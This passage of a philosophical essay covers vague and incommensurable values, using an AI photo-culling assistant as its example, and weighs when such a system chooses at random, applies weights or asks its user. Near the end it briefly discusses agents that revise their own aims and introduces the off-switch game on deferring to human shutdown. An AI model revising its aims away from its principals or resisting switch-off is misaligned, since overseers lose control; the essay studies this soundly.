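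A coin toss is harmless when options tie, as with Williams's two equally attractive cupcakes, where tossing is exactly as good as taking either one. It is not harmless in the Cabinet. Suppose the broker adds a payment worth 1 if Alpha lets a fair coin decide. If she is Omega, tossing is worth 56 and investing is worth 100. If she isn't, tossing is worth −94 and rejecting is worth −90. No sharpening ranks the toss best, so Caprice forbids it, although it permits both acts the coin might select. For the album, a toss scores 5.3 against the landscape's 6.2 if *w* is 0.4, and 5.2 against the portrait's 5.6 if *w* is 0.6. It matches the best picture only if *w* is exactly 7/13, where the two pictures tie.

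This seems to conflict with Randomize, but Williams distinguishes choosing at random from choosing *to* randomize. If Alpha arbitrarily decides to invest, she has taken a side and can act consistently with it later. Tossing a coin keeps her neutral, and the result gives her no reason to turn down a later offer that would undo it. Williams admits that it is puzzling to prefer making the decision oneself.

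The distinction matters little for software. An assistant's arbitrary pick has to come from a random number or an accident of its design, such as the order of the files. It matters more whether the assistant treats the result as binding afterwards.

An assistant can reasonably choose at random if the options tie, or if the choice matters too little to justify further thought. For example, it might choose this way between two borderline snapshots to show on Mara's screen today. When it must pick arbitrarily, a random number is safer than file order, which might favour one kind of photograph every time. It should record that the pick was random, so that it doesn't later mistake the pick for evidence of her taste.

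### Trading down one acceptable step at a time

When Mara changed her mind between Monday and Tuesday, she ended up with a slightly worse landscape. An assistant that applies Caprice afresh to each decision could make the same two swaps, from the improved landscape (*Q* = 9.2) to the portrait and then to the original landscape, even if she never changed her mind. Each swap is supported by some sharpening, but together they lower the album's score by 0.12 points if *w* is 0.4 and by 0.08 if *w* is 0.6.

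Randomizing doesn't prevent the loss if the assistant makes a fresh random choice each time. It would make the first swap with probability 3/11 and the second with probability 9/13, so it would make both about 19% of the time.

Williams repairs the rules with what he calls a scoreboard, a list of the remaining sharpenings. Whenever the agent acts, it removes from the list every sharpening that would have ruled out the action. After the first swap, only weights of at least 6/11 remain. The portrait is better than the original landscape at all of these weights, so the assistant refuses the second swap. Each course of action then has the same overall chance as if the assistant had drawn one sharpening at random at the start and used it throughout.

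The scoreboard makes earlier choices work like precedents, so the order of the questions matters. Suppose all thresholds from 4.5 to 5.5 count equally. A photograph that always scores 4.6 has a 10% chance of staying if the assistant considers it first, but a 50% chance if the assistant has just kept one that always scores 4.7. Williams uses this effect to explain why people going through a sorites series feel pressure to call the next item red after calling the last one red. He notes that the model doesn't easily explain why people often go back and reverse their last few answers once they switch.

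A precedent can also affect decisions it shouldn't. Suppose the assistant arbitrarily gives the last place in Mara's album to the portrait and removes every weight below 7/13. The sharp but impersonal photograph with *Q* = 8 and *M* = 2 had an even chance of staying in her collection. Its chance is now only about 10%, even though nobody has learned anything new about Mara.

A narrower rule would prevent the loss without this effect. The assistant could refuse any swap that leaves it with something that is worse, on every sharpening, than an option it has already given up. This rules out returning to the original landscape and doesn't affect the rest of the collection. The assistant would still have to check that its decisions respect the penumbral connections between photographs.

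### Why should earlier choices matter?

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that repairs of this kind have no justification. His subject is imprecise belief, but the argument applies to imprecise weights as well. In his example, Sally cares only about money, and her probability for rain is the whole range from 10% to 80%. Somebody offers her two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees her $5. Yet she may refuse A because the probability of rain might be above 60%, and then refuse B because it might be below 40%. Elga takes it as obvious that refusing both is irrational.

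Sally could always bet according to the middle of her range, 45%. But she would then value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, and it would be hard to see why she needed a range. She could narrow her range whenever she acts, as on the scoreboard. But then wearing a raincoat would make her more confident of rain, although her choice of coat is no evidence about the weather. Or she could keep her beliefs and plan to make her later choices fit the earlier ones. Then she may refuse Bet B if it is the only bet on offer, but not if she has already refused Bet A. Elga objects that the money at stake in Bet B is the same either way, and Sally cares only about money. He concludes that a perfectly rational person has precise probabilities.

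The philosopher Sarah Moss replied in 2015 that people with imprecise beliefs can change their minds. On her view, someone who acts on an imprecise belief identifies with one precise opinion within the range, and may identify with another later. As Lennertz (2022) notes, she reasons by analogy with moral dilemmas. Sartre's student might decide to stay with his mother and later decide to leave, without either decision being irrational. If we judge each choice by the person's outlook at the time, someone who changes her mind between the two bets can rationally refuse both.

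This is a good defence of Mara, whose outlook may change between Monday and Tuesday, but it doesn't excuse the assistant, which is supposed to apply her standard. If her outlook stays the same, the assistant makes two opposite swaps only because it drew two different random numbers.

Elga's objection to planning is also weaker against the assistant than against Sally. Elga asks why Sally should keep to a plan once she could abandon it without penalty. The assistant's designer chooses its policy before the first swap, and every sharpening ranks a policy that prevents the loss above one that allows it. The assistant can then follow that policy without reconsidering it at each step.

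The simplest such policy would be to draw one weight and one threshold at random and use them for all 10,000 photographs. Lennertz discusses a similar rule for beliefs and asks in what sense a person who follows it still lacks a precise belief. The assistant would still have a use for the range of weights and thresholds, because it shows which results depended on the draw, and Mara might want to check those.

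### Staying uncertain or making up one's mind

Williams discusses another of Elga's puzzles, about waiting. Alpha can invest now, reject now, or take a small payment worth 1 and decide in five minutes. Waiting earns her something and keeps both options open, so she should obviously wait. But she knows that she will then choose at random, with even chances. As with the coin, waiting is worth 56 if she is Omega and −94 if she isn't. On every sharpening, deciding at once is better, so the rules seem to require her to turn down free money.

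One solution is to use each sharpening to rank complete plans. "Wait, then invest" is worth 101 if Alpha is Omega, and "wait, then reject" is worth −89 if she isn't. Each is better, under its own sharpening, than every plan of acting now, so waiting is best under both. Alpha can remain uncertain throughout, and the scoreboard only records which plans her actions still fit.

Williams's other solution is *mind-making*. When Alpha invests, she forms a new belief that she is Omega, although she has no grounds for it. Before she decides, each sharpening includes the assumption that she will act rationally later, which means doing what is best on that sharpening. Waiting therefore comes out best again. Williams is drawn to this solution but doesn't want his theory to depend on it.

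An extrapolator should prefer the solution that leaves the uncertainty in place. If the assistant formed the belief that Mara's weight is above 7/13, it would attribute to her an answer she had never settled on. Mara herself may be able to settle the question by deciding, a possibility that constructivists develop.

### Three families of answers

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams compares mind-making with two other families of views about what to do when it is indeterminate what one ought to do. One of these families, which includes epistemicism, treats indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty.

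Another family of views revises the usual account of truth. An indeterminate claim may be neither true nor false (a *gap*), both true and false (a *glut*), or true to some degree. Williams gives the example of a bowerbird that values an outcome by the number of blue things in it, and that can create either one blue object or two borderline blue ones. If the rule counts only things of which it is *true* that they are blue, a gap theorist counts the borderline objects as zero and recommends the single blue one, while a glut theorist counts them as two and recommends the pair. A degree theorist adds up the degrees. If each borderline object is blue to degree 0.6, the total is 1.2 and the pair is better, but at degree 0.4 the total is 0.8 and the single object is better. In each case, the recommendation is determinate even though it is indeterminate whether the borderline objects are blue.

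This method doesn't help when it is indeterminate how to balance two values, as with the album. Both gap and glut theorists can then say that either option is permissible, but this can be too lenient. Suppose you promised the bird something blue and can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. You should clearly bring the spoon, yet on these views the fork is permissible too. Degree theorists avoid the problem by recommending the option permissible to the highest degree, and Williams considers theirs the best view in this family.

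Mind-making also permits any option that is not determinately wrong. Williams defends this by arguing that no one has grounds to criticize the choice. Someone who says that Alpha was wrong to invest must assume that she isn't Omega, which is as groundless as assuming that she is, and a critic who assumes neither has nothing to object to. Williams adds that a good agent will still bring the spoon, because only bringing the spoon reliably keeps the promise.

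The best theory in each family therefore favours the spoon. Similarly, if Mara promised her sister a wedding picture, the assistant should send one of the bride, not the car park, whichever theory of vagueness is right. The theories disagree when every option is doubtful. For the album, averaging and the degree theory both favour the landscape if the weights are equal, while mind-making leaves the choice open.

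### Does a frontier only postpone the choice?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that keeping values separate does not resolve conflicts between them, because multi-objective methods "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it". An AI system can store a Pareto frontier instead of a single score, but it must select one option from the frontier when it acts. It can use an implicit weighting, which brings back the common measure that the frontier was meant to avoid. It can select arbitrarily, which Spizzirri thinks means giving up the claim to be aligned with human values. Or it can ask a person each time, which is impractical at scale and shows what the person prefers, not what is right.

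The warning about hidden weights is correct. If the assistant always chooses the higher-quality picture when the sharpenings disagree about two photographs, the results are exactly the same as setting Mara's weight to 0.4. Over thousands of photographs, this rule would systematically remove blurred pictures of people she loved. Randomize avoids that bias, but the 9/13 chance it gives the landscape still depends on an assumption about how much each weight counts.

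The claim about arbitrary selection is too strong. Choosing either the landscape or the portrait for the album is consistent with everything Mara's standard settles, but choosing a badly underexposed landscape is not. Several arbitrary choices can together violate her standard. For example, the assistant might make a series of swaps that leaves her with a worse landscape, or delete both the street scene and the snapshot of her father when her standard settles that at least one of them is worth keeping. The assistant can check for such combinations.

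Asking a person is also more practical than Spizzirri suggests, because the assistant needs to ask only where the sharpenings disagree. That could still mean more than 3,000 of Mara's 10,000 photographs if their scores were spread evenly, so the assistant would need questions that settle many cases at once. The objection that her answers show only her preferences is weak here, since the assistant is trying to find out what *she* thinks is worth keeping. It is stronger in Spizzirri's example of content moderation, because one person's answer cannot settle how to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy for millions of people.

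A system with a single score also faces these three options, because somebody had to set its weights by judgement, by an arbitrary default or by fitting them to data. If the system stores only the scores, nobody can later see which photographs it deleted because of that choice of weights.

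## Constructivism: the answer is made by deciding

The assistant can use the rules for filling the last place in Mara's album when there is no answer, but Mara herself may be able to create one. *Constructivism* about gaps is the view that a gap has no answer until the person makes one by deciding. If Mara looks at both pictures and decides that the album is for her grandmother, the portrait becomes the better picture by her standard. It was not better before she decided, so deciding on the landscape would not have been a mistake.

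An epistemicist would say that Mara's decision could be wrong, because her weight for memory already had an exact value. A supervaluationist can agree with the constructivist that the matter was unsettled and that she may settle it either way. Constructivists add that Mara's decision has the authority to make the answer part of her standard, and that the same answer from a coin toss, a relative or a piece of software does not.

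### A view about gaps and a view about all value

The philosopher Sharon Street defends a much wider constructivism. In papers from 2006 onwards, she argues that nothing is valuable independently of creatures who value things, and that a person's reasons to act follow from the values they already hold, together with the ordinary facts. She accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants other people to suffer would be making no mistake by his own standards.

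Street's view leaves much room for discovery. Something may follow from Mara's values without her noticing, as a theorem follows from unexplored axioms. Constructivism about gaps applies only where nothing further follows. Someone could accept Street's view and still think that each person's values settle every case. Chang, by contrast, thinks that many reasons don't depend on anyone's will, but that people can create new ones when those reasons don't settle a choice.

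### Does an improved Mara already have the answer?

Perhaps Mara doesn't need to create an answer. A version of her with more information and time might not be torn, and the assistant could use that version's verdict. Joe Carlsmith examined this hope in a 2021 essay on the limits of idealized values. He questions the view that something is valuable for a person if, and *because*, an idealized version of that person would value it. On this view, the idealized self's verdict makes things valuable rather than being evidence of value that was already there, so what is valuable for a person depends on how we idealize them.

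Idealization works well for factual mistakes. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot without feelings, and he would stop caring if he knew. Idealization is harder when someone has a sadistic desire that she wishes she didn't have, or three moral intuitions that can't all be right. If a robot had "maximize paperclips" written into its program, we could make it cleverer and check that its goal stayed the same. But people have conflicting desires, habits and principles, which idealization is supposed to turn into consistent values. We can't choose an idealization by checking that it preserves the person's true values, because on this view those values are its output.

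We might try to choose one by giving the person all the facts, without consulting their attitudes. Carlsmith finds this the most attractive option, since a fully informed person has nothing left to learn from the world. But the facts don't determine how to weigh one ultimate aim against another.

The order in which someone learns the facts might also change the result, which is called *path dependence*. Railton's account depended on this not happening. Carlsmith thinks it happens often in ordinary life, as when somebody falls in love with an admirer of the Stoics, moves house with her, reads Seneca and makes new friends. For Mara, suppose that reading her grandmother's letters moves her weight for memory four-fifths of the way from its current value to 0.6, and a photography course moves it four-fifths of the way to 0.4. She ends up with the same information in either order, but not the same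 weight. If she starts at 0.5 and reads the letters first, she ends at about 0.44, where the landscape scores 5.9 and the portrait 4.6. If she takes the course first, she ends at about 0.56, where the portrait scores 5.4 and the landscape 5.1.

New information can also change someone's values in ways they would now reject. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, would turn him into an egoist. He now thinks reading it would brainwash him, though afterward he would think it had shown him the truth. If his true values are whatever the right idealization produces, he can't use them to decide whether the right idealization includes reading the novel.

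Another option is to choose the idealization based on the person's actual attitudes. Mara would say which kind of reflection she trusts, and the assistant would predict where it leads. But she may be torn about that too. Carlsmith compares this with telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to hold a vote under the best rule. This approach also gives her opinions about methods authority over everything else she cares about, without explaining why. If a method she trusts would make her give up something she loves, she could reasonably reject the method. People can also be wrong about which methods to trust.

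If we appeal instead to the method she *would* choose after idealization, we have to specify the idealization, which makes the argument circular. It doesn't help much to require that the person a method produces endorse that method, because a brainwashed person may regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem either, because if ten copies of Mara spent a thousand years checking each step, we could still ask why there weren't a hundred copies.

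Carlsmith convincingly objects to the claim that one idealization defines a person's values. His objections are weaker against small idealizations with a clear purpose. For example, when the assistant imagines Mara judging her last photograph as carefully as her first, Mara can recognize the improvement and say whether she wants it.

### What most idealized selves agree on

Carlsmith falls back on whatever most of a person's idealized selves agree on. He doubts that many of his own would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so doing so would be a mistake for him even if they disagreed about much else. Similarly, both informed versions of Mara would keep a photograph with *Q* = 9 and *M* = 7.

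This resembles the supervaluationist's test, but the two can give different results because an admissible sharpening must respect Mara's clear verdicts, while an idealized self may overturn them. If every highly educated version of Mara came to find family pictures sentimental, they would all delete photographs that she now clearly wants. The assistant should treat their agreement as a reason to show her what they noticed, but not as permission to delete anything.

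Carlsmith concludes that when a person's idealized selves disagree, the person sometimes has to make choices that create their values instead of conforming to an existing standard. These choices come up throughout reflection, whenever someone decides which argument to trust or what kind of person to become. Carlsmith also says that we may reject our idealized selves even if they all agree. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply refuse to follow that self. On this view, idealized selves give advice, and the person decides how much of it to follow.

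This freedom can't extend to ordinary facts. Alfred can't give a robot feelings by deciding it has them, and Lonnie can't decide that milk will cure his dehydration. Carlsmith's conclusion is more plausible for ultimate aims, but he admits he has no full account of how a choice could create a value without being arbitrary.

In the comments on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that idealization doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but defended it as a rule of thumb. People who are busy fending off disasters will struggle to work out what is good, and they might reasonably trust a version of themselves without those pressures. That version could choose the next small improvement, the improved version could choose the one after that, and so on. Christiano expected this process to fix the most obvious problems but leave hard questions about which idealizations are best.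 He added that even the early steps involve value judgements, because they can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Carlsmith thought it reasonable to defer to such a version of oneself.

Wei Dai, another commenter, asked whether the view might be a temporary substitute until people understand morality better. Defining mathematical truth as whatever an idealized version of you would believe might once have been useful in the same way. Carlsmith replied that he used to think of it this way, but had come to doubt that "do your idealization procedure" describes anything definite. He also rejected the idea that values exist independently of everyone's attitudes, partly because its defenders can't explain how we would know about such values. Wei Dai considered this weak evidence, since humans may not be clever enough to have found the explanation yet.

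Wei Dai's caution matters most for moral questions. If a moral question has an answer that nobody has found, someone who "creates" an answer may get it wrong. It is much harder to believe that there is an undiscovered truth about whether a landscape or a portrait belongs in Mara's album.

### Commitment

Chang (2017) has a more detailed account of how deciding could create an answer. *Hard Choices* distinguishes two kinds of reasons by their source. *Given* reasons come from facts outside the will, such as the fact that a career in law pays well. *Will-based* reasons exist because a person has committed to something. When two careers are on a par, someone can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and so make it true that, all things considered, she has most reason to become a philosopher. Someone else with the same given reasons could commit to the financial security of law.

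*Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (Chang 2013) explains commitment with an example in which you have been casually seeing a man called Harry, who needs a kidney. Your given reasons don't settle whether to give him one of yours. If you commit to Harry, you *will* his need to be a reason for you. Chang compares this with inventing the word "glig" and stipulating that it means "clearly written, interesting, and insightful".

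She argues that a commitment can't be a belief that the relationship is special, because two people with the same evidence could reasonably differ in whether they commit. It can't be a desire, because people can't start wanting something just by deciding to. It also isn't an intention, because intending to cut off your thumb gives you no reason to cut it off.

A commitment can't always change which option you have most reason to choose. Suppose you are a cancer researcher close to finding a vaccine, and the anaesthetic for donating a kidney to Harry would ruin your work. You have most reason to keep your kidney, and a commitment to Harry would narrow the difference but not reverse it. Similarly, Mara could commit to the portrait or the landscape, but committing to a badly underexposed landscape wouldn't make it the right picture for her album. Mara is also the only person who can create will-based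 reasons for herself. If her sister could create them for her, Mara could will something to be a reason for herself while her sister willed that it wasn't.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang says that a person may *drift* instead of committing, for example by studying law because it is the easiest path or will please their parents. Drifting is rational too, since the given reasons don't favour either option. A commitment isn't permanent either. Mara could withdraw hers the next day, although by then she might have promised her sister a copy of the album.

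### Is a commitment arbitrary?

If Mara has a stronger reason to commit to the portrait than to the landscape, there was no gap for her commitment to fill. If she doesn't, her commitment seems no better grounded than a coin toss. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang acknowledges that the power to create reasons by willing seems mysterious, and argues that social practices, moral principles and human interests don't adequately explain it.

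Her main defence is that willing something to be a reason presupposes that willing can create reasons, so it would be odd if a commitment only activated a reason that came from somewhere else. But an activity can rest on a false presupposition, as casting a spell presupposes that spells work. The comparison with "glig" doesn't settle the matter either, because a private word means whatever its inventor uses it to mean, and whether reasons work that way is the point in dispute.

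Chang also argues that if all our reasons were given, we would only discover what to do and never help to determine it. This may explain why we would like to have that power, but it doesn't show that we have it.

The objection still proves less than it seems to. Mara has a good reason to choose the portrait, since it is the last picture of her grandmother, and lacks only a reason to prefer it to the landscape. Her decision is arbitrary only in that sense, but it can change what she should do later. If she decides that the album is for her grandmother, she may write captions about her and arrange the other pages around the portrait. Replacing the portrait would then spoil the album. That is an ordinary given reason to keep it, and an extrapolator can recognize such reasons without deciding whether the will has a special power to create others.

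### Preferences that form when someone asks

Psychologists have found that people sometimes form a preference while answering a question about it. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked 173 students to choose between bets in pairs. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a modest prize, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other offered a smaller chance of a larger prize, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. These two bets are worth almost the same on average. The students later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Choosing the safer bet but putting a higher price on the long shot is called a *preference reversal*, and 127 of the 173 students did this in *every* pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

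Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino and found reversals there too. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that the effect didn't matter for economics, but it persisted under their controls. When they used real money, participants who had chosen the safer bet priced the long shot higher about 70% of the time. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

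Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a different effect in 2005, which they called *choice blindness*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the *rejected* photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap at once in about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Many gave reasons that fitted only the face they had turned down. One said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

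The research group later found similar effects for jam and tea in a supermarket. In a 2012 survey about moral issues, it secretly reversed the meaning of some statements after people had rated them, and 69% of the 160 participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. In a 2014 study, people who had been given the wrong face were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again, apparently because the false belief that they preferred it had changed their preference.

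These experiments don't show that people construct *every* preference on the spot. Lichtenstein and Slovic chose bets that were nearly equal in value, so a small influence could change which one people preferred. Few people would reverse their preference between winning $4 and winning $400. Even people who reverse may have stable preferences. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1990 that inconsistent choices caused only about a tenth of the reversals, and that most of the rest occurred because people overpriced the long shot. If so, people's choices may reflect what they want better than their prices do. Reversals also became much rarer in a 1990 experiment where inconsistent participants repeatedly lost money to a trader.

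Choice blindness shows that people keep poor track of their choices, but they may still have had reasons when they chose. In a 2013 study by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, participants noticed about a third of the swaps without help and 80% after an interviewer helped them recall how they had chosen.

Mara's record also counts against the view that she constructs everything. All 200 of her judgements fit a rule with one weight and one threshold, each within a narrow range, which would be very unlikely if she had invented her preferences afresh each time. Her answers are most likely to be new constructions where her standard gives the least guidance, as with the album, and in those cases the assistant has to avoid steering her.

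### Predicting a decision and making it

Suppose the assistant predicts that Mara would choose the portrait if it asked her. An epistemicist treats this prediction as evidence about a fact that already exists, while a constructivist thinks Mara's choice would create the fact. If the assistant puts the portrait in the album without asking, Mara never makes that choice, so on the constructivist view she hasn't made the portrait the better picture.

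One objection is that nothing is lost if the prediction is certain, because Mara gets the same picture with less trouble. This seems right when only the result matters. Someone who orders a friend's usual coffee without asking doesn't deprive him of anything important.

But some decisions do more than select a result. A surgeon who is certain that a conscious patient would agree to an operation still needs the patient's agreement, because a prediction isn't permission. Similarly, if Mara is making the album as a present for her sister, it may matter to both of them that she chose the pictures herself, though she probably doesn't feel that way about a borderline snapshot of a car park.

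In a 2026 interview (*Ruth Chang*, Cherwell), Chang considers whether it would matter if AI systems went wrong only in hard cases. She compares them with well-meaning parents who decide what career their child should have and whom the child should marry. Even if none of the parents' choices is bad, a child who followed them all would become the person the parents wanted. The comparison is persuasive for choices that shape a life, or for thousands of small choices that together shape a person's taste, but it has little force against a single snapshot.

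The objection also depends on there being only one thing to predict. Suppose Mara would certainly choose the landscape if the assistant asked which picture would look better on the page, and the portrait if it asked which she would miss more. Both predictions are correct, but they conflict, so they can't both reveal the answer. An assistant that acted on one of them would be settling the matter itself, by choosing which question to consider. If she would choose the portrait however anyone asked, her standard probably favoured it already and had no gap here. Being certain of her choice therefore makes asking her unnecessary mainly when her standard already contained an answer.

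Mara can decide that the assistant's best guess is good enough for snapshots, rather than judge thousands of undecided photographs one by one. That decision is hers even if she never sees the guesses.

### Could an AI agent settle the choice itself?

Even if people can settle hard choices by changing themselves, Wang thinks AI agents can't. An agent that could recognize incommensurable options would still have no way to resolve the choice between them, which he calls the *Resolution Problem*. Resolving a choice, in his sense, means moving from having no preference to having one through deliberation that changes the agent. Tossing a coin or applying a fixed weight selects an option but doesn't resolve the choice. If Sartre's student thought hard and decided to join the Free French, he would have changed himself in a way that a coin toss couldn't.

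Wang says that no known technology lets AI agents revise their objectives as people revise their desires. Some systems can modify their own reward functions, but only within a framework that humans designed for human purposes. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, since people also revise their desires with minds that evolution and upbringing gave them. A language model agent can already write down new priorities during a task and then follow them. Whether it is then revising its aims or only carrying out the aims it got from training depends on what we take its aims to be.

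Wang also asks whether we should *want* agents to have this ability. An agent that could change its aims might adopt ones that conflict with ours. It would only need to adjust them within certain limits to settle a hard choice, but he thinks those limits might be difficult to draw. An agent whose aims kept changing would also be harder to understand. And some decisions about what to sacrifice for what may be for humans to make, even if a machine could make them.

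But the alternatives don't always work. A self-driving car often has no time to ask, and choosing at random seems wrong when the stakes are high. Wang also argues that random selection breaks the connection between an agent's internal state and what it does, so if we ever want to hold AI agents responsible for hard choices, they would have to resolve those choices themselves. He calls this a big "if", and the argument is weak even if we grant it. Someone who tosses a coin over a serious matter is still responsible for tossing it, and a company that designs a car to choose at random is responsible for that design. Wang doesn't decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

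The case against is much clearer for an extrapolator. Suppose Mara's assistant could reflect on the two pictures, revise its aims and come to prefer the portrait. It would then have its own preference, but Mara's standard would be as unsettled as before. The assistant's reflection might still give her something useful, such as a new thought about what the album is for, which she could accept or reject when she decides.

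## Asking the person or deferring the decision

An assistant that can't find a verdict can ask Mara for one. *Asking* means getting a new judgement from the person before acting. *Deferring* means leaving the matter to the person's later self, or to someone else with authority over it. If Mara looks at the photograph with *Q* = 5 and *M* = 5 and says "keep", the assistant should keep it whichever theory of gaps is right, though the theories disagree about what her answer does.

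An epistemicist would treat her answer as evidence of a threshold she already had, but as weak evidence, because the photograph is too close to where the boundary might be for her to tell reliably which side it is on. A supervaluationist would say she has added a clear verdict to her standard, which rules out every sharpening with a threshold above 5. A constructivist would say her answer made the photograph worth keeping, and that there was no correct answer before she gave it.

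The difference matters if Mara sees the same photograph on Friday and says "delete". An epistemicist treats the two answers as conflicting evidence and goes back to a probability of about one half. A supervaluationist concludes that the first answer was not a clear verdict after all, and restores the thresholds it had ruled out. A constructivist lets Friday's decision replace the earlier one, since Mara made the standard and may change it. Instead of guessing which of these fits, the assistant can ask her whether she has changed her mind or whether the picture could go either way.

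### What a question is worth

Wrongly deleting a photograph is a loss of 10 and wrongly keeping one is a loss of 1, so keeping this photograph without asking has an expected loss of 0.5. Asking Mara also has a loss, because it takes her time and patience. If her answer is always right, that is the only loss from asking. Asking is therefore better than keeping the photograph unasked if that loss is 0.3, but worse if it is 0.6.

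More generally, if *p* is the chance that a photograph is worth keeping, the assistant's lowest expected loss without asking is the smaller of 1 − *p* and 10*p*. That is also the most a perfect answer is worth. For photographs whose score is the same at every weight, this limit is 0.1 at a score of 5.4, 0.5 at a score of 5.0 and 0.9 at a score of 4.6. Asking is therefore most useful for a photograph that Mara would probably delete but that the assistant should not risk deleting without her, rather than for one with even chances.

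These limits assume a perfect answer. Suppose instead that Mara's answer misrepresents her standard with probability *e*, whether or not the photograph is worth keeping. For the photograph with even chances, following her answer then has an expected loss of 5.5*e*, plus the loss from asking. If asking adds a loss of 0.3, it reduces the total expected loss only when *e* is below about 3.6%. An epistemicist has reason to doubt that anyone is so reliable this close to the boundary.

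On a constructivist view, Mara's decision creates the verdict, so she can't get it wrong except by misunderstanding the facts. The sums stay the same, but the 0.5 becomes a forecast of how she would decide, and the loss is that the assistant may keep a picture she would have chosen to delete.

### One question for many photographs

If Mara has a second photograph that always scores 5, one question can settle both. It avoids an expected loss of 1.0, so it is now worth asking even if asking it loses 0.6.

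The saving grows with the size of the collection. If her "keep" rules out thresholds above 5, every photograph that scores at least 5 at both ends of her range of weights now stays. The undecided region shrinks from 32.5% to 24.6% of the chart of *Q* against *M*, and it shrinks by the same amount if she says "delete". If her photographs were spread evenly over the chart, that one answer would settle nearly 800 of them.

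The assistant could then ask about her weight, *w*, by having her choose between a sharp but impersonal picture (*Q* = 8, *M* = 2) and a blurred but treasured one (*Q* = 2, *M* = 8), which both score 5 if *w* is 0.5. Her weight is below 0.5 if she would rather keep the sharp one, and above 0.5 if she would rather keep the blurred one. Either answer reduces the undecided region to about 17%, so two questions settle roughly 1,500 photographs. A question about a photograph scoring 5.4 would help much less, because the assistant can already predict the answer nine times in ten.

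Whether Mara's answer applies to other photographs depends on what she was deciding. She may have kept the first one because she likes that beach, without meaning to set a standard for the rest. And if the sharp and blurred pictures are on a par, her choice between them needn't show how she weighs their qualities. The assistant should therefore show her what would follow from her answer, for example a dozen other photographs it would keep, and ask whether she wants that too. An epistemicist would use her reaction as further evidence of her standard. For a constructivist, this second question is what gives the assistant authority over the other photographs.

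### Chang's machine that stops and waits

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, accepts that machines will make choices for people, since algorithms already decide what news people see and who gets a mortgage. Engineers keep a human "in the loop" in several ways, such as requiring a person to launch a weapon or letting a person cancel the machine's decision. Chang proposes that the machine should bring in a human when it recognizes that two options are on a par. It should then, in a phrase that Wang quotes, "halt its processing and await human input".

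She argues that other difficult choices don't need this treatment, because a machine may in principle settle cases of uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness by tossing a coin. The claim about uncertainty is too broad. When the assistant is uncertain whether Mara's photograph is worth keeping, tossing a coin to decide whether to keep or delete it has an expected loss of 2.75, against 0.5 for keeping it. Under uncertainty, a coin toss is harmless only when the options have equal expected loss. An uncertain case can therefore give as much reason to ask as a hard one.

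Chang made her other argument in a February 2025 talk, which Cheng reports in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. Chang said that a machine might predict how a person would commit but could never make the commitment for them. If nobody commits, she argued, the machine's values diverge from the person's. This is the constructivist's reason for asking, and it applies even to an assistant that predicts perfectly.

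Chang is trying to build such a system. Oxford's Faculty of Law describes the one-year project in *The Parity Model*. She leads it with the roboticist Nick Hawes, and the team includes Kit Fine, whose account of vagueness underlies supervaluationism. The project is funded by the British research funder UKRI and uses simplified "toy" models. In one strand, on recruitment, the system flags when two candidates present a hard choice, and the hiring committee says which values matter most for the post. Another strand is an app that takes a person's own dilemma, checks whether it is a hard choice, sets out the values at stake and invites them to make a commitment.

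In the recruitment example, the committee's answer also shapes the algorithm's later behavior, which fits poorly with Chang's own theory. If two candidates are on a par, a committee that commits to originality over reliability has decided about one post, and next year's committee is free to commit the other way. A system that applies the first answer to later posts treats it as a discovery about the employer's values. To avoid this, the system would need to ask each committee whether its answer was a policy for future hiring or a decision about the current post.

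Chang told Cherwell that the change would be expensive but necessary for alignment. Wang doubts that it is necessary. He points out that people have long let ordinary software make choices for them, and nobody required mortgage software to detect when two applicants were incommensurable. It would be a double standard to fault only AI systems for failing to do so. He also thinks that stopping to ask often defeats the purpose of delegating. Trading algorithms, military systems and self-driving cars often have to act before anyone could reply.

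The comparison with older software is limited because a bank's staff wrote the mortgage program's rules and could read them, so people had already made the hard choices. By contrast, nobody has chosen the weight that Mara's assistant would silently apply to her grandmother's portrait. Wang also grants that AI agents have more general tasks and less direct supervision, which makes the same fault more serious in them.

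One of Wang's examples shows how to combine speed with human input. When a donor's liver becomes available, a rule has to rank the patients immediately. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of such rules on past American transplant data. They recorded deaths, transport distances and regional differences in access under each rule, and left policymakers to choose among the best ones. The policymakers decide in advance how much regional fairness is worth in lives, so surgeons don't have to wait for a committee's decision. Mara could do the same by setting a policy for borderline snapshots and asking to see only portraits of people who have died.

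### The off-switch game

Chang wants designers to make machines ask. Some AI researchers have looked for conditions under which a machine's own objective would give it a reason to let a person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose objective is to do what is best for a human, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to her, where *U* may be positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for her to let it proceed or switch it off.

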